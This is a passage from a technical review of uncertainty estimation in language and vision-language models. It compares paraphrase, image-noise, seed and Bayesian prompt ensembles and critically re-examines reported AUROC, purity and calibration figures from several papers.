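A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase has no disagreement to measure. The mathematics that Song and colleagues use to justify rewording also shows this limit. They treat the correct answer as a function f* and the model as an approximation f, both of which return a number. If small random changes to the input leave f* unchanged, the variance of the model's output is approximately

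σ² ‖∇f‖² sin² θ

where σ is the size of the changes, ∇f is the gradient of f, and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and f*. A large variance shows that the model reacts to differences that should not matter. A small variance does not show that the model is right. If f always equals f* + 5, the two gradients are identical and the variance is zero, but every answer is wrong.

Unanimous errors also limit how high the AUROC can be. Let a be the share of wrong answers with zero disagreement and b the share of right answers with zero disagreement. Even if the score ranks everything else perfectly, the AUROC cannot exceed

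1 − a + ab/2

Arana and colleagues found 101 errors in 520 cases, and in 40 of them the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. So a is 40% and b is 91%, which limits the AUROC across all cases to 0.78. All five answers came from the same wording, so paraphrasing might have exposed some of the 40 errors, as it did with the question about Jay-Z. But paraphrasing cannot expose an error whose cause is present in every version of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues give missing evidence as one such cause. For example, if a case report leaves out a biopsy result, rewording the instruction eight ways does not supply it.

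The conformal sets have the same weakness. On the document-summary questions, they contained an average of 1.00 options when only the test questions were reworded, and 5.8% of them omitted the correct answer. This is within the user's 10% tolerance, but the size of a set is little help in identifying which answers are wrong. Finding such errors requires another source of information, such as a reference work, a human expert or perhaps a model trained on different data.

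### When to average, abstain or ask

Taking the majority answer over several wordings helps if the model is right under most of them. Suppose a model answers five wordings of a yes/no question independently. The majority is right 84% of the time if each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance, which is worse than using a single answer. Paraphrasing can also damage the question, as Mistral's lost accuracy shows. It makes sense to compare the accuracy of the majority and original answers on some labelled questions before relying on the majority.

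When the question is clear but the answers differ, abstaining is often better than voting. The threshold should depend on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as passing the question to a person, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 20%. At the error rates that Arana and colleagues measured, it should give the unanimous answers and pass the other questions to a person. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the limit falls to 5%, and the system should pass on even the questions with unanimous answers, because 9.5% of those answers were wrong.

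Another option is to let the model try again. When a model's five answers disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Correcting all 61 unstable errors and none of the 40 stable ones would give exactly that accuracy. Retrying every prompt supposedly gave 100%, which would mean that even GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on the multiple-choice questions. This is hard to believe, so the size of the improvement needs confirmation.

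Asking the user is useful only if the user has the missing information. This is typically the case when the model answers each wording consistently but gives different answers to different wordings, and these answers fit different readings of the question. The system can check by stating each reading explicitly, as Hou and colleagues do, and asking the model again. If the model now gives the same answer however each clarified question is worded, the user should choose the reading. If its answer still changes with the wording, the user probably cannot help, and the system should look up the answer or abstain.

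## Wording and image as separate sources in vision-language models

Changing the question, the picture or both can change a vision-language model's answer. Different kinds of model use the wording differently. A matching model compares a picture with written descriptions and picks the closest one, while a generative model processes the picture and the question together and writes an answer.

### Matching models

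The best-known matching model is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021. One part of CLIP, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and another, the text encoder, turns a text into a vector of the same length. To sort butterflies, someone puts each species name into a template, such as "a photo of a monarch" and "a photo of a viceroy", and encodes the resulting phrases. For picture x, template t and class c, the probability is

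p_t(c | x) = exp(s f(x)·w_{t,c}) / Σ_k exp(s f(x)·w_{t,k})

where f(x) is the picture's vector, w_{t,c} is the vector of the class description, and s is a scale learned in training, about 100. Both vectors have length 1. The last layer of an ordinary image classifier has the same form, but there the vectors w are weights learned from labelled pictures. In CLIP the text encoder supplies them, so each template makes a different classifier before anyone shows it a picture.

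Small differences in similarity matter because the similarities are multiplied by 100. Suppose a picture's similarity is 0.30 to "a photo of a monarch" and 0.29 to "a photo of a viceroy". The scaled scores are 30 and 29, which gives "monarch" a probability of 73%. If another template gives similarities of 0.28 and 0.29, the probability of "monarch" drops to 27% and the predicted label changes to "viceroy".

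Radford and colleagues used this variation to raise accuracy. On ImageNet, "a photo of a" followed by the class name did 1.3 percentage points better than the class name alone, and an ensemble of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Some templates described a drawing or a bad photo, so the templates differed in meaning as well as wording, but the correct class stayed the same. For each class, the researchers averaged the 80 text vectors and scaled the result back to length 1. This left one vector per class, so the ensemble took no more computation to run than a single template.

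Averaging the vectors also hides the disagreement. To measure paraphrase uncertainty in a matching model, a researcher must keep the 80 sets of weights separate, compute the probabilities under each, and split the entropy as for a seed ensemble. This takes little extra computation because the picture is encoded only once. But all 80 classifiers use the same picture vector, so if the image encoder doesn't capture the black line on the hindwing that distinguishes a viceroy from a monarch, changing the template can't recover it.

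### Generative models

Rewording the question changes a generative model's input but not its weights. The probability of an answer a, p(a | v, q), depends jointly on the image v and the question q.

In an early test, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues asked models which of three captions did not fit a picture (*Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, 2024). On one group of pictures, the open model BakLLaVA got 83% right when the prompt asked which caption "does not match" the image and 56% when it asked which "does not correspond to" it. With the "does not match" wording, moving the wrong caption from last place to first lowered the score from 83% to 62%. GPT-4o was steadier, with scores at most 9 points apart on two paraphrased prompts that kept the captions in the same order.

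### Using consistency to decide when to abstain

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested whether changes in a model's answer could show when it should abstain. Their procedure needs no access to the model's internals.

1. The model under test answers a question about a picture.
2. A second, small model receives the picture and that answer, and writes questions that the answer would fit.
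3. The first model answers up to five of these questions about the same picture.
4. The consistency score is the share of these answers that match the original one.

The second model never sees the original question, so many of its questions are not paraphrases. For "What is this object, please?", with the answer "scissors", one generated question was "what are the scissors being used for?" Khan and Fu acknowledge this and argue that the questions only need to have the same answer, but the answer to this one isn't "scissors", and its wording gives "scissors" away. Their score therefore depends on both paraphrase uncertainty and whether the second model can write a sensible question for the answer, which may be difficult when the answer doesn't fit the picture.

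The table shows results for BLIP, an older model with about 200 million weights, on OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that need outside knowledge. In each case BLIP starts with the questions whose answers it is most confident in and stops when the error rate reaches the limit. The last column is calculated from Khan and Fu's statement that about 40% of the questions had five matching answers.

| Error rate allowed | Coverage, all questions | Coverage within the five-match group | The same, as a share of all questions |
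|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% | 18% |
| 30% | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| 40% | 61% | 95% | 38% |

Over the whole test set, requiring five matches before applying the confidence threshold makes the system answer fewer questions at the same error rate. The third column looks like a large improvement because it leaves out the 60% of questions that the consistency requirement rejects.

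Consistency was also weaker than confidence when used alone. Answering only the questions with five matches gave an error rate between 40% and 45%, while answering the same number of questions, chosen by BLIP's highest confidence, gave about 30%. Answering every question gave 52%. Consistency is therefore useful mainly when the provider hides the model's probabilities. It helped less on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models. With an error rate of 40% allowed, the model could answer 51% of all questions and 53% of those in the five-match group.

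### Changing the question or the picture

In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared changes to the wording with changes to the image, using 22 generative models and seven multiple-choice datasets. They had a language model turn each question into an instruction, shorten it or lengthen it. Separately, they blurred the image, brightened it or rotated it by 90 degrees. None of these six changes should alter the correct answer.

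They rescale each score so that scores are comparable across datasets with different numbers of options. If s is the raw score and r is the score expected from random answers, the rescaled score is (s − r)/(1 − r) whenever s is at least r. On a question with two options, a rescaled consistency of 0.63 means that 81.5% of the answers stayed the same.

| Change | Consistency with the original answer | Accuracy |
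|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 |
| Question as an instruction | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Shorter question | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Longer question | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Blurred picture | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Brighter picture | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Rotated picture | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Average consistency is 0.71 for the three rewordings and 0.70 for the three picture changes, and Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that models are similarly sensitive to both kinds of change. These particular changes did have similar effects, but the similarity depends on how strong they were. More brightening would presumably have lowered the average for the picture changes, and there is no common scale for matching an amount of brightening to a longer sentence.

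They also made changes that should alter a consistent model's answer, such as replacing "longer" with "shorter" in the question or exchanging the correct picture for an incorrect one. The average score was 0.09 for opposites and 0.00 for exchanged pictures, so the models changed their answers about as often as random guessing would. Tests that use only harmless changes can therefore mislead, because a model that ignores the picture will pass any test of stability under blur or noise.

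The largest models within a family were the most consistent. Across all 11 changes, consistency among the InternVL2 models rose from 0.31 with 1 billion weights to 0.71 with 40 billion. All 22 models are now several generations old. Schmalfuss and colleagues varied the question and the picture one at a time, so their results cannot show whether a blurred picture makes a model more sensitive to wording.

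### The argument against rewording picture questions

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, argue that rewording the prompt is a poor way to find out whether a model is unsure about a picture, because the answers depend more on the wording than on the visual evidence. To test this, they paired each of L paraphrases with each of M altered versions of the picture, collected an answer for each pair, and grouped the L × M answers by meaning.

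They then measured purity. The text purity of a group is the share of its answers that came from its most common paraphrase, and its image purity is the share that came from its most common picture version. Averaged over the groups, with larger groups counting for more, these are

P_T = (1/LM) Σ_c max_l n_c(l) and P_I = (1/LM) Σ_c max_m n_c(m)

where n_c(l) is the number of answers in group c from paraphrase l, and n_c(m) is the number from picture version m.

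With four paraphrases and four picture versions, a model gives 16 answers, one for each combination. If two paraphrases always produce "pouch" and the other two always produce "bag", the answers form two groups of eight. In each group, four answers come from each of two paraphrases and two come from each of the four picture versions, so text purity is 50% and image purity is 25%. The figures would be reversed if the answer depended only on the picture version, with the same two-two split.

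The researchers ran the test on VILP, a set of 900 questions, many with pictures that contradict what the wording suggests.

| Model | Text purity | Image purity | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% | 15.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% | 2.8 |

Text purity is higher than image purity for every model, though only slightly for Gemma 3. Whether this means that wording matters more depends partly on the number of paraphrases (L) and picture versions (M). When all the answers are the same, text purity is 1/L and image purity is 1/M. With two paraphrases and eight picture versions, that is 50% and 12.5%, even though neither the wording nor the picture affected the answer. Huy and colleagues do not give L and M for this test, but they used eight of each in a related measurement, so equal numbers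 are plausible here. Their example grids also show stripes in which one paraphrase gets the same answer across all the picture versions, which unequal numbers would not produce.

Purity also rises when the answers form many small groups, because an answer in a group of its own counts as 100% pure on both measures. An image purity of 38.8% therefore does not prove that changing the picture affected the answers. Shuffling the answers across the grid would show how much purity to expect by chance, but the paper does not report this baseline.

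The two kinds of change also differed in strength. In the related measurement, Huy and colleagues used a separate model to turn each picture and question into a joint embedding, and measured how far each change moved it. The picture changes were mild random noise, with a standard deviation of 20 on pixel values that normally run from 0 to 255. On four datasets, paraphrases moved the embedding four to five times as far as the noise did. Huy and colleagues present this as a reason to avoid paraphrases, but it also means that the purity test probably compared a large change with a small one. Stronger noise might have reversed the test's result. The picture changes in *PARC* were easy to see and had about as much effect as rewording.

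The purity test is fairly good evidence that most of the pooled disagreement comes from the wording when someone combines ordinary paraphrases with faint image noise, but it is weak evidence that models are generally more sensitive to words than to pictures.

### Does image noise predict errors better?

Huy and colleagues propose changing only the picture. Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, judges the model's greedy answer to the original picture. It then collects one answer for each of ten noisy copies at a temperature of 1, groups them by meaning, and picks a typical answer from each group. The uncertainty is

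u = Σ w_k w_j d(p_k, p_j), summed over all k ≠ j

where w_k is the share of answers in group k, p_k is its typical answer, and d is the distance in meaning between two answers. If six answers are "pouch" and four are "bag", with a distance of 0.8, the uncertainty is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.384.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures that require general knowledge. VL-Uncertainty is an earlier method that changes the wording and the picture together.

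| Method | What varies | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Random draw | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.775 |
| Khan and Fu | Question | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.602 | 0.720 | 0.734 |
| VL-Uncertainty | Question and picture | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.616 | 0.706 | 0.781 |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | Picture | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.798 | 0.792 |

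The picture-only method did best on all five models, but the methods also calculate their scores differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of what each one varies. In a cleaner comparison that kept the semantic entropy formula and added only the noise, AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma 3 and from 0.747 to 0.788 for Qwen3-VL. The new scoring formula added another 0.003 to 0.022, so most of the improvement came from the noise.

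The paper also reports a gain of 0.095 from adding noise to another formula, SNNE, on Gemma 3. That figure is probably wrong, because it is measured from a starting value of 0.651, which the main results list for LLaVA-NeXT. They list 0.700 for Gemma 3, which would roughly halve the gain. Correcting the starting value for Qwen2.5-VL in the same way would turn a gain of 0.020 into a loss of 0.024.

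Huy and colleagues did not test paraphrases with their own formula, so they have not shown that noise works better than paraphrases when everything else is equal. Liu, Wang and He (2025) tested rewording more fairly in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*. They gave GPT-4o a picture with two true and two false descriptions, and asked it to choose a true one. They compared ten rephrased prompts with ten repetitions of the original prompt, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

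| Score | VL-CheckList, repeated | VL-CheckList, rephrased | CREPE, repeated | CREPE, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different answers | 0.676 | 0.733 | 0.582 | 0.611 |
| Average probability | 0.723 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.651 |

Rephrasing raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 with the same number of requests and the same answers to judge. Image noise gave a similar gain, though with different models and questions. Variation caused by wording can therefore help predict errors on picture questions, even if it does not indicate whether the picture is ambiguous.

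Image noise probably also measures more than visual ambiguity. Huy and colleagues tested this by adding noise either inside or outside the objects that the question and answer mentioned. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside the objects, 0.783 with noise everywhere and 0.752 with noise only outside them. With the same formula and no noise, it was 0.711 for Qwen2.5-VL, which appears to be the model used in this test. Noise outside the objects therefore gave more than half the gain of full-image noise. Some of the gain may come from moving the model away from a single confident answer, whatever the cause of its uncertainty.

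### What each change measures

| What varies | What stays fixed | What disagreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw only | Wording and picture | The model gives several answers a substantial probability for this exact input |
| Wording | Picture | The answer depends on how someone asks |
| Harmless picture changes | Wording | The answer depends on visual details that should not matter |
| Wording and picture together | Neither | One or both matter, but the total does not show which |
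| Picture replaced by a blank one | Wording | The answer depends on the picture at all |

At a temperature above zero, sampling adds to the disagreement in every row. A change to the picture needs the same check as a paraphrase, because it can alter the correct answer. Blur can make a road sign unreadable, rotation can turn "left of" into "above", and a colour shift can make an orange butterfly look yellow.

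A change in the model's answer is a good sign only when the real picture is replaced with a blank one. If a model still answers "yes, two monarchs" when the photograph is completely black, its answer to the real photograph may have come from the wording alone, even if that answer stays the same when noise is added.

### Two recent uses of rewording

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained a confidence estimator, a small network that predicts from the model's hidden state whether the model's answer is correct. Training penalized the network for being nearly as confident with a black picture as with the real one. Its AUROC averaged 0.786 across five models and seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a similar network trained without black pictures.

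One comparison method, prompt ensembles, used paraphrases. GPT-5-mini wrote ten rewordings of each question, leaving any answer options unchanged. The model being tested answered the original and the ten rewordings with greedy decoding. The confidence in each answer was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the final confidence was the average of the 11 values. The method's AUROC averaged 0.600 across the five models, with 0.735 for DeepSeek-VL2, 0.685 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.618 for Gemma 3, 0.529 for Qwen3-VL and 0.434 for InternVL3.5.

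These poor results are weak evidence about paraphrase disagreement, because the method never compares the answers. If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, with a probability of 95% each time, the final confidence is still 95%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also do not report the same score for the original wording alone, so their results cannot show whether averaging over paraphrases helped.

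The method came from robotics. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each instruction, such as "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The simulated robot always followed the original instruction. Zollo and Zemel used the other versions only to estimate its chance of success before it moved. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the movements it chose under each version.

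The table shows results over 500 trials for each set of tasks. The last column gives the Brier score from always predicting the actual success rate as the confidence, calculated from the success rates in the paper.

| Model and tasks | ECE, original | ECE, rephrased | Brier score, original | Brier score, rephrased | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
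| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Rephrasing clearly reduced OpenVLA's calibration error but had little effect on the other three models. The Brier scores barely changed, and in five of the six cases a constant confidence equal to the exact success rate did better. An operator would not know that rate in advance, but the comparison shows that even with rephrasing, the models' confidence did little to identify which trials would fail.

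Rewording also changed the planned movements. OpenVLA's first movement exactly matched the original in all six directions of motion for only 10% to 43% of the rephrased instructions, depending on the tasks. Most differences were small, averaging 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. For outputs like these, measuring the size of the changes makes more sense than counting them.

### A design that varies wording, picture and both

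A grid like the one Huy and colleagues used can separate the effects of wording and picture if it has several answers in each cell. Suppose someone asks the butterfly question in V wordings about K versions of the photograph, n times each. Let p_vk be the share of "yes" answers in a cell, p_v the average for a wording, p_k the average for a picture version and p̄ the overall average. The total variance p̄(1 − p̄) is the sum of four parts:

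- Wording: (1/V) Σ (p_v − p̄)²
- Picture: (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²
- Combination: (1/VK) Σ (p_vk − p_v − p_k + p̄)²
- Random draw: (1/VK) Σ p_vk(1 − p_vk)

| | Original picture | Noisy picture | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wording B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The total variance here is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the wording, 0.09 from the picture, 0.01 from the interaction between them, and 0.10 from the random draw. The interaction is above zero because noise in the picture lowers the "yes" rate by 0.4 under wording A and by 0.8 under wording B. Changing only the wording or only the picture from the original would not reveal this difference.

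A real measurement needs a larger grid, such as five wordings by five versions of the picture. With two answers per cell, that takes 50 requests per question. The following steps make the result easier to interpret.

1. Check that every paraphrase and every picture version leaves the correct answer unchanged. Include the originals in the grid.
2. Use the same number of wordings and picture versions, so that chance affects both equally.
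3. Repeat the measurement at two or three noise levels, since the picture's share depends on the strength of the change. Report the levels.
4. Group the answers from all the cells together by meaning.
5. Compare the shares with those expected by chance. If N = VKn is the number of answers, these are (V − 1)/(N − 1) for wording, (K − 1)/(N − 1) for the picture and (V − 1)(K − 1)/(N − 1) for the combination. In the 50-request design they are 8%, 8% and 33%, so a combination share of 30% is no evidence of an effect.
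6. Ask the original question about a black picture as well, to find answers that do not depend on the photograph.

To find out whether varying the wording, the picture, or both best predicts errors, a researcher needs a separate comparison with the same number of requests for each method. With 20 requests per question, the four methods could be: repeating the original input 20 times, asking ten wordings twice each about the original picture, asking the original wording twice about each of ten versions of the picture, and asking twice about each of ten pairs in which both differ. The researcher should score all four sets of answers with the same formula and check how well each score predicts errors in the model's answer to the original wording and picture.

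The split can also help a user decide what to do about an uncertain answer. If the picture part is large and the wording part small, a sharper photograph may help more than another paraphrase. If the wording part is large, the user can check whether the question has two readings. When both are small and the model gives the same answer for the black picture, neither step is likely to help, and someone should check the answer against the photograph.

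## How paraphrase ensembles and seed ensembles differ

Researchers do almost the same arithmetic on the answers from seed ensembles and paraphrase ensembles, so the two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse.

### The two averages

Suppose a laboratory has S copies of a model, with weights w_1 to w_S, that differ only in their training seed. For an input x, the seed ensemble gives answer y the probability

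p_seed(y | x) = (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s)

Now suppose someone has only one copy, with weights w, and V paraphrases of the question, r_1(x) to r_V(x). The paraphrase ensemble gives y the probability

p_para(y | x) = (1/V) Σ p(y | r_v(x), w)

For both kinds of ensemble, disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. According to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), researchers moved from varying weights to varying prompts because the size of current language models makes the older methods hard to apply.

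Hou and colleagues explain why disagreement between models trained with different seeds can indicate missing knowledge. Training pushes every model towards the true distribution of answers. If all the models had reached it, they would agree, so disagreement means that at least one has not. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they all have, because they may have learned the same mistake. Disagreement between one model's answers to faithful paraphrases can also indicate missing knowledge, but those answers all come from one training run, so they cannot show what another run would have learned.

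A seed ensemble has a similar gap, because all its copies learn from the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure this gap. The method trains B copies on the full training set, then makes B new training sets by drawing examples at random from the original and trains B copies on each. Differences between copies trained on the same set come from the seed, and differences between sets come from the data. With B = 5, this takes 30 training runs.

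### What each ensemble can detect

| | Paraphrase ensemble | Seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The wording | The weights |
| What stays fixed | The weights | The input, including its wording |
| Meaning of zero disagreement | This copy gives the same answer to all the wordings tried | All the copies tried give the same answer to this wording |
| Errors that stay hidden | Mistakes this copy makes under every wording, including those peculiar to its training run | Mistakes that every copy learned, including a shared misreading of this wording |
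| Cost of ten answers | Ten paraphrases to write and check, ten runs of one model | Ten training runs, ten sets of weights to store, one run of each |
| Access needed | Permission to send prompts | The training data and recipe, and the computing power to use them |
| Possible remedy | Clarify the question, average over wordings or fine-tune on paraphrases | Average the copies, add training data or test the copies on data from the intended setting |

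Members of either kind of ensemble can agree completely for a bad reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, warn that a medical vision-language model can be perfectly consistent across paraphrases because it ignores the X-ray. In their earlier test of six models, flip rates ranged from 8% to 58%, and a low rate did not show that a model used the image. Retraining with different seeds might not expose the problem, because the copies could all learn to ignore the X-ray and agree for that reason.

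The errors that paraphrase ensembles miss overlap only partly with those that seed ensembles miss. A mistake peculiar to one training run may appear under every paraphrase, but a model trained with another seed would probably not repeat it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in its greedy answer and in all 15 random samples. On these errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low figures follow almost directly from selecting errors that the model repeated every time, which left no disagreement to measure.

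Their comparison between models is more informative. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This may be partly because Llama3.1-70B is much larger and makes fewer mistakes overall. The two models also differ in their training data and design, so two seeds of one model would probably share more errors than this. Tan and colleagues resampled answers without rewording the questions, so some of the errors might also have changed under a paraphrase.

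They used a second model to look for these errors. A small classifier estimated from the second model's hidden state whether each answer was wrong, and they combined this estimate with one from the original model's hidden state. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.792 to 0.866. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models' hidden states, but no retraining of either language model.

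Seed ensembles are usually too expensive because each copy of the model has to be trained and stored. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that one copy of T5-XXL, a large language model for its time, took up 42 GiB. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that seeds disagree less as models grow, so a seed ensemble may also be less useful for larger models. A paraphrase ensemble needs no extra training, but its paraphrases have to be checked.

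### The closest counterpart in image classification

An image classifier has no question to reword, but someone can alter the photograph and run the same classifier again. The butterfly classifier could receive the original picture, a mirror image and a version shifted by a few pixels, all of which should get the same label. Researchers call this test-time augmentation. *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection* (2022) gives its formula next to that of a seed ensemble:

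p_aug(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | t_j(x), w)

Here t_1 to t_M are random alterations and w is one fixed set of weights. Replacing the alterations with paraphrases gives the formula for a paraphrase ensemble. Both methods test whether a single trained model's output stays the same when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, so test-time augmentation is closer to a paraphrase ensemble than a seed ensemble is.

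The two methods also share some weaknesses. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that altering test images can turn many correct predictions into incorrect ones, and vice versa, depending on the type of alteration, the network and the amount of training data. It lists how different alterations affect the uncertainty estimate as an open question. The same question applies to the choice of paraphraser for language models.

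Training can reduce the signal that either method finds. Image classifiers trained with augmentation, for example, have already learned to ignore such changes. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) compares ordinary confidence from one run with confidence from altered copies on STL-10, a set of small photographs. For a network trained without augmentation, using altered copies raised the score for separating right from wrong answers from 89.4 to 91.6 out of 100, a gain of 2.1 points before rounding. The gain was 1.3 points for the same kind of network trained with augmentation. This is only one pair of networks, but paraphrasing could similarly become less useful for detecting errors in a model fine-tuned on paraphrases.

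The comparison between paraphrasing a prompt and shifting an image has limits. A program can shift every photograph by exactly three pixels, but a paraphraser may change the meaning of a question without anyone noticing. An ordinary classifier also has no instruction to reword, such as "Label this review as positive or negative", because its task is built into its last layer.

Some researchers combine several copies of a model with altered inputs. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) gives each ensemble member its own random alteration of the image, which requires no more runs than the ensemble alone. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of deep ensembles, but their probabilities fitted the correct labels less well until they were rescaled. The design is useful for making predictions, but it can't show whether the weights or the alterations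 caused the members to disagree, because both change together.

### Can a wording act as a parameter?

Some researchers compare prompts to weights instead of altered inputs. Their argument is that a user of a commercial model cannot adjust its weights but can adjust its instruction, so the instruction is the part of the system that the user fits to data. Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, therefore call prompts "textual parameters" and apply Bayesian inference to them. They start with a prior p(θ), which describes what a good instruction θ should look like, and update it with a set D of labelled examples:

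p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Π p(y_i | x_i, θ)

An instruction that makes the correct answers y_i more probable gets a higher weight. The prediction for a new question is the weighted average of the predictions under each instruction.

Nobody can list every possible instruction, so Ross and colleagues collect a sample of good ones with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

1. Start with a general instruction, such as "Answer the question. Think step-by-step."
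2. Ask a language model to suggest an improved version θ′.
3. Accept it with probability min(1, g(θ′)q(θ | θ′) / g(θ)q(θ′ | θ)), where g is the prior times the probability of the labelled answers, and q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of suggesting θ′ when the current instruction is θ. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early instructions and keep some of the later ones at regular intervals.
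5. Ask the new question once with each of the instructions kept, and pool the answers.

The q terms correct for the tendencies of the model that writes the suggestions. Without them, phrases it uses often would be overrepresented in the sample. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses a related method but accepts suggestions with probability min(1, p(D | θ′)/p(D | θ)), computed on a small batch of examples. This rule omits the prior and the q terms, so the accepted texts may partly reflect the writing model's tendencies.

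Ross and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, using ten answers per question for each method. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and QASPER contains questions about research papers. The last column gives the AUROC for recognizing QASPER questions that Ross and colleagues made unanswerable by removing the paper.

| Method | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Accuracy, QASPER | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, QASPER | AUROC, unanswerable |
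|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 47.8% | 56.5% | 0.180 | 0.262 | 0.756 |
| Reworded question | 43.7% | 43.7% | 0.187 | 0.285 | 0.482 |
| Reworded instruction | 47.3% | 59.7% | 0.184 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| Optimized instruction, repeated | 46.6% | 58.8% | 0.177 | 0.216 | 0.666 |
| Bayesian sample of instructions | 48.6% | 60.9% | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.779 |

The Bayesian sample did best in every column of the table. On a third set, 30 competition mathematics problems, it had the highest accuracy but not the best calibration. Its largest lead is over reworded questions, which had lower accuracy than the unchanged prompt on both sets in the table, so some of the paraphrases may have damaged the questions. Compared with plain rewording of the instruction, it gained only 1.2 points of accuracy on QASPER and 0.013 of AUROC, though the improvement in calibration is clearer. Each set in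 the table has only 100 questions, and the method used labelled examples that plain rewording did not need.

These results support treating the instruction as something to fit, but they don't show that disagreement between instructions measures uncertainty in the model's weights. Suppose two instructions start with equal weight, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% under one and 70% under the other on every labelled example. After 20 examples, Bayes' rule gives the better instruction 94% of the weight, because (0.8/0.7)^20 is about 14. After 100 examples it has practically all the weight, so the disagreement between instructions almost disappears. But the model still gives wrong answers a probability of 20%, because the examples were used only to choose between instructions and didn't change the model's weights.

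The subtitle of the 2025 version of *Textual Bayes* refers to quantifying "uncertainty". The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 changes this to the more precise "prompt uncertainty".

*Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower claim for a similar method, BayesPE. The method takes several instructions with the same meaning and uses a small labelled set to learn a weight for each. The paper describes the result as an approximate Bayesian input layer that gives a lower bound on the model's expected error. This description fits a paraphrase ensemble, which varies only the model's input and leaves all the later layers unchanged.

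How much weight the best instruction gets depends on the method. BayesPE adds a term that spreads the weight over several instructions. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) gives a formula that counts this term once for every labelled example. With that formula, the weights in the example above would stay at 53% and 47% however many labelled examples there were. Bayes' rule counts the term only once, which gives 94% and 6% after 20 examples. Anyone reporting disagreement from a weighted prompt ensemble should therefore report the weights too.

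The parameter view also suits instructions better than questions. An instruction, like a parameter, stays the same from one input to the next, so its wording can be fitted on a labelled set. A rewording of "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" applies only to that question, so it can't be fitted this way and is instead an altered input, like a shifted photograph.

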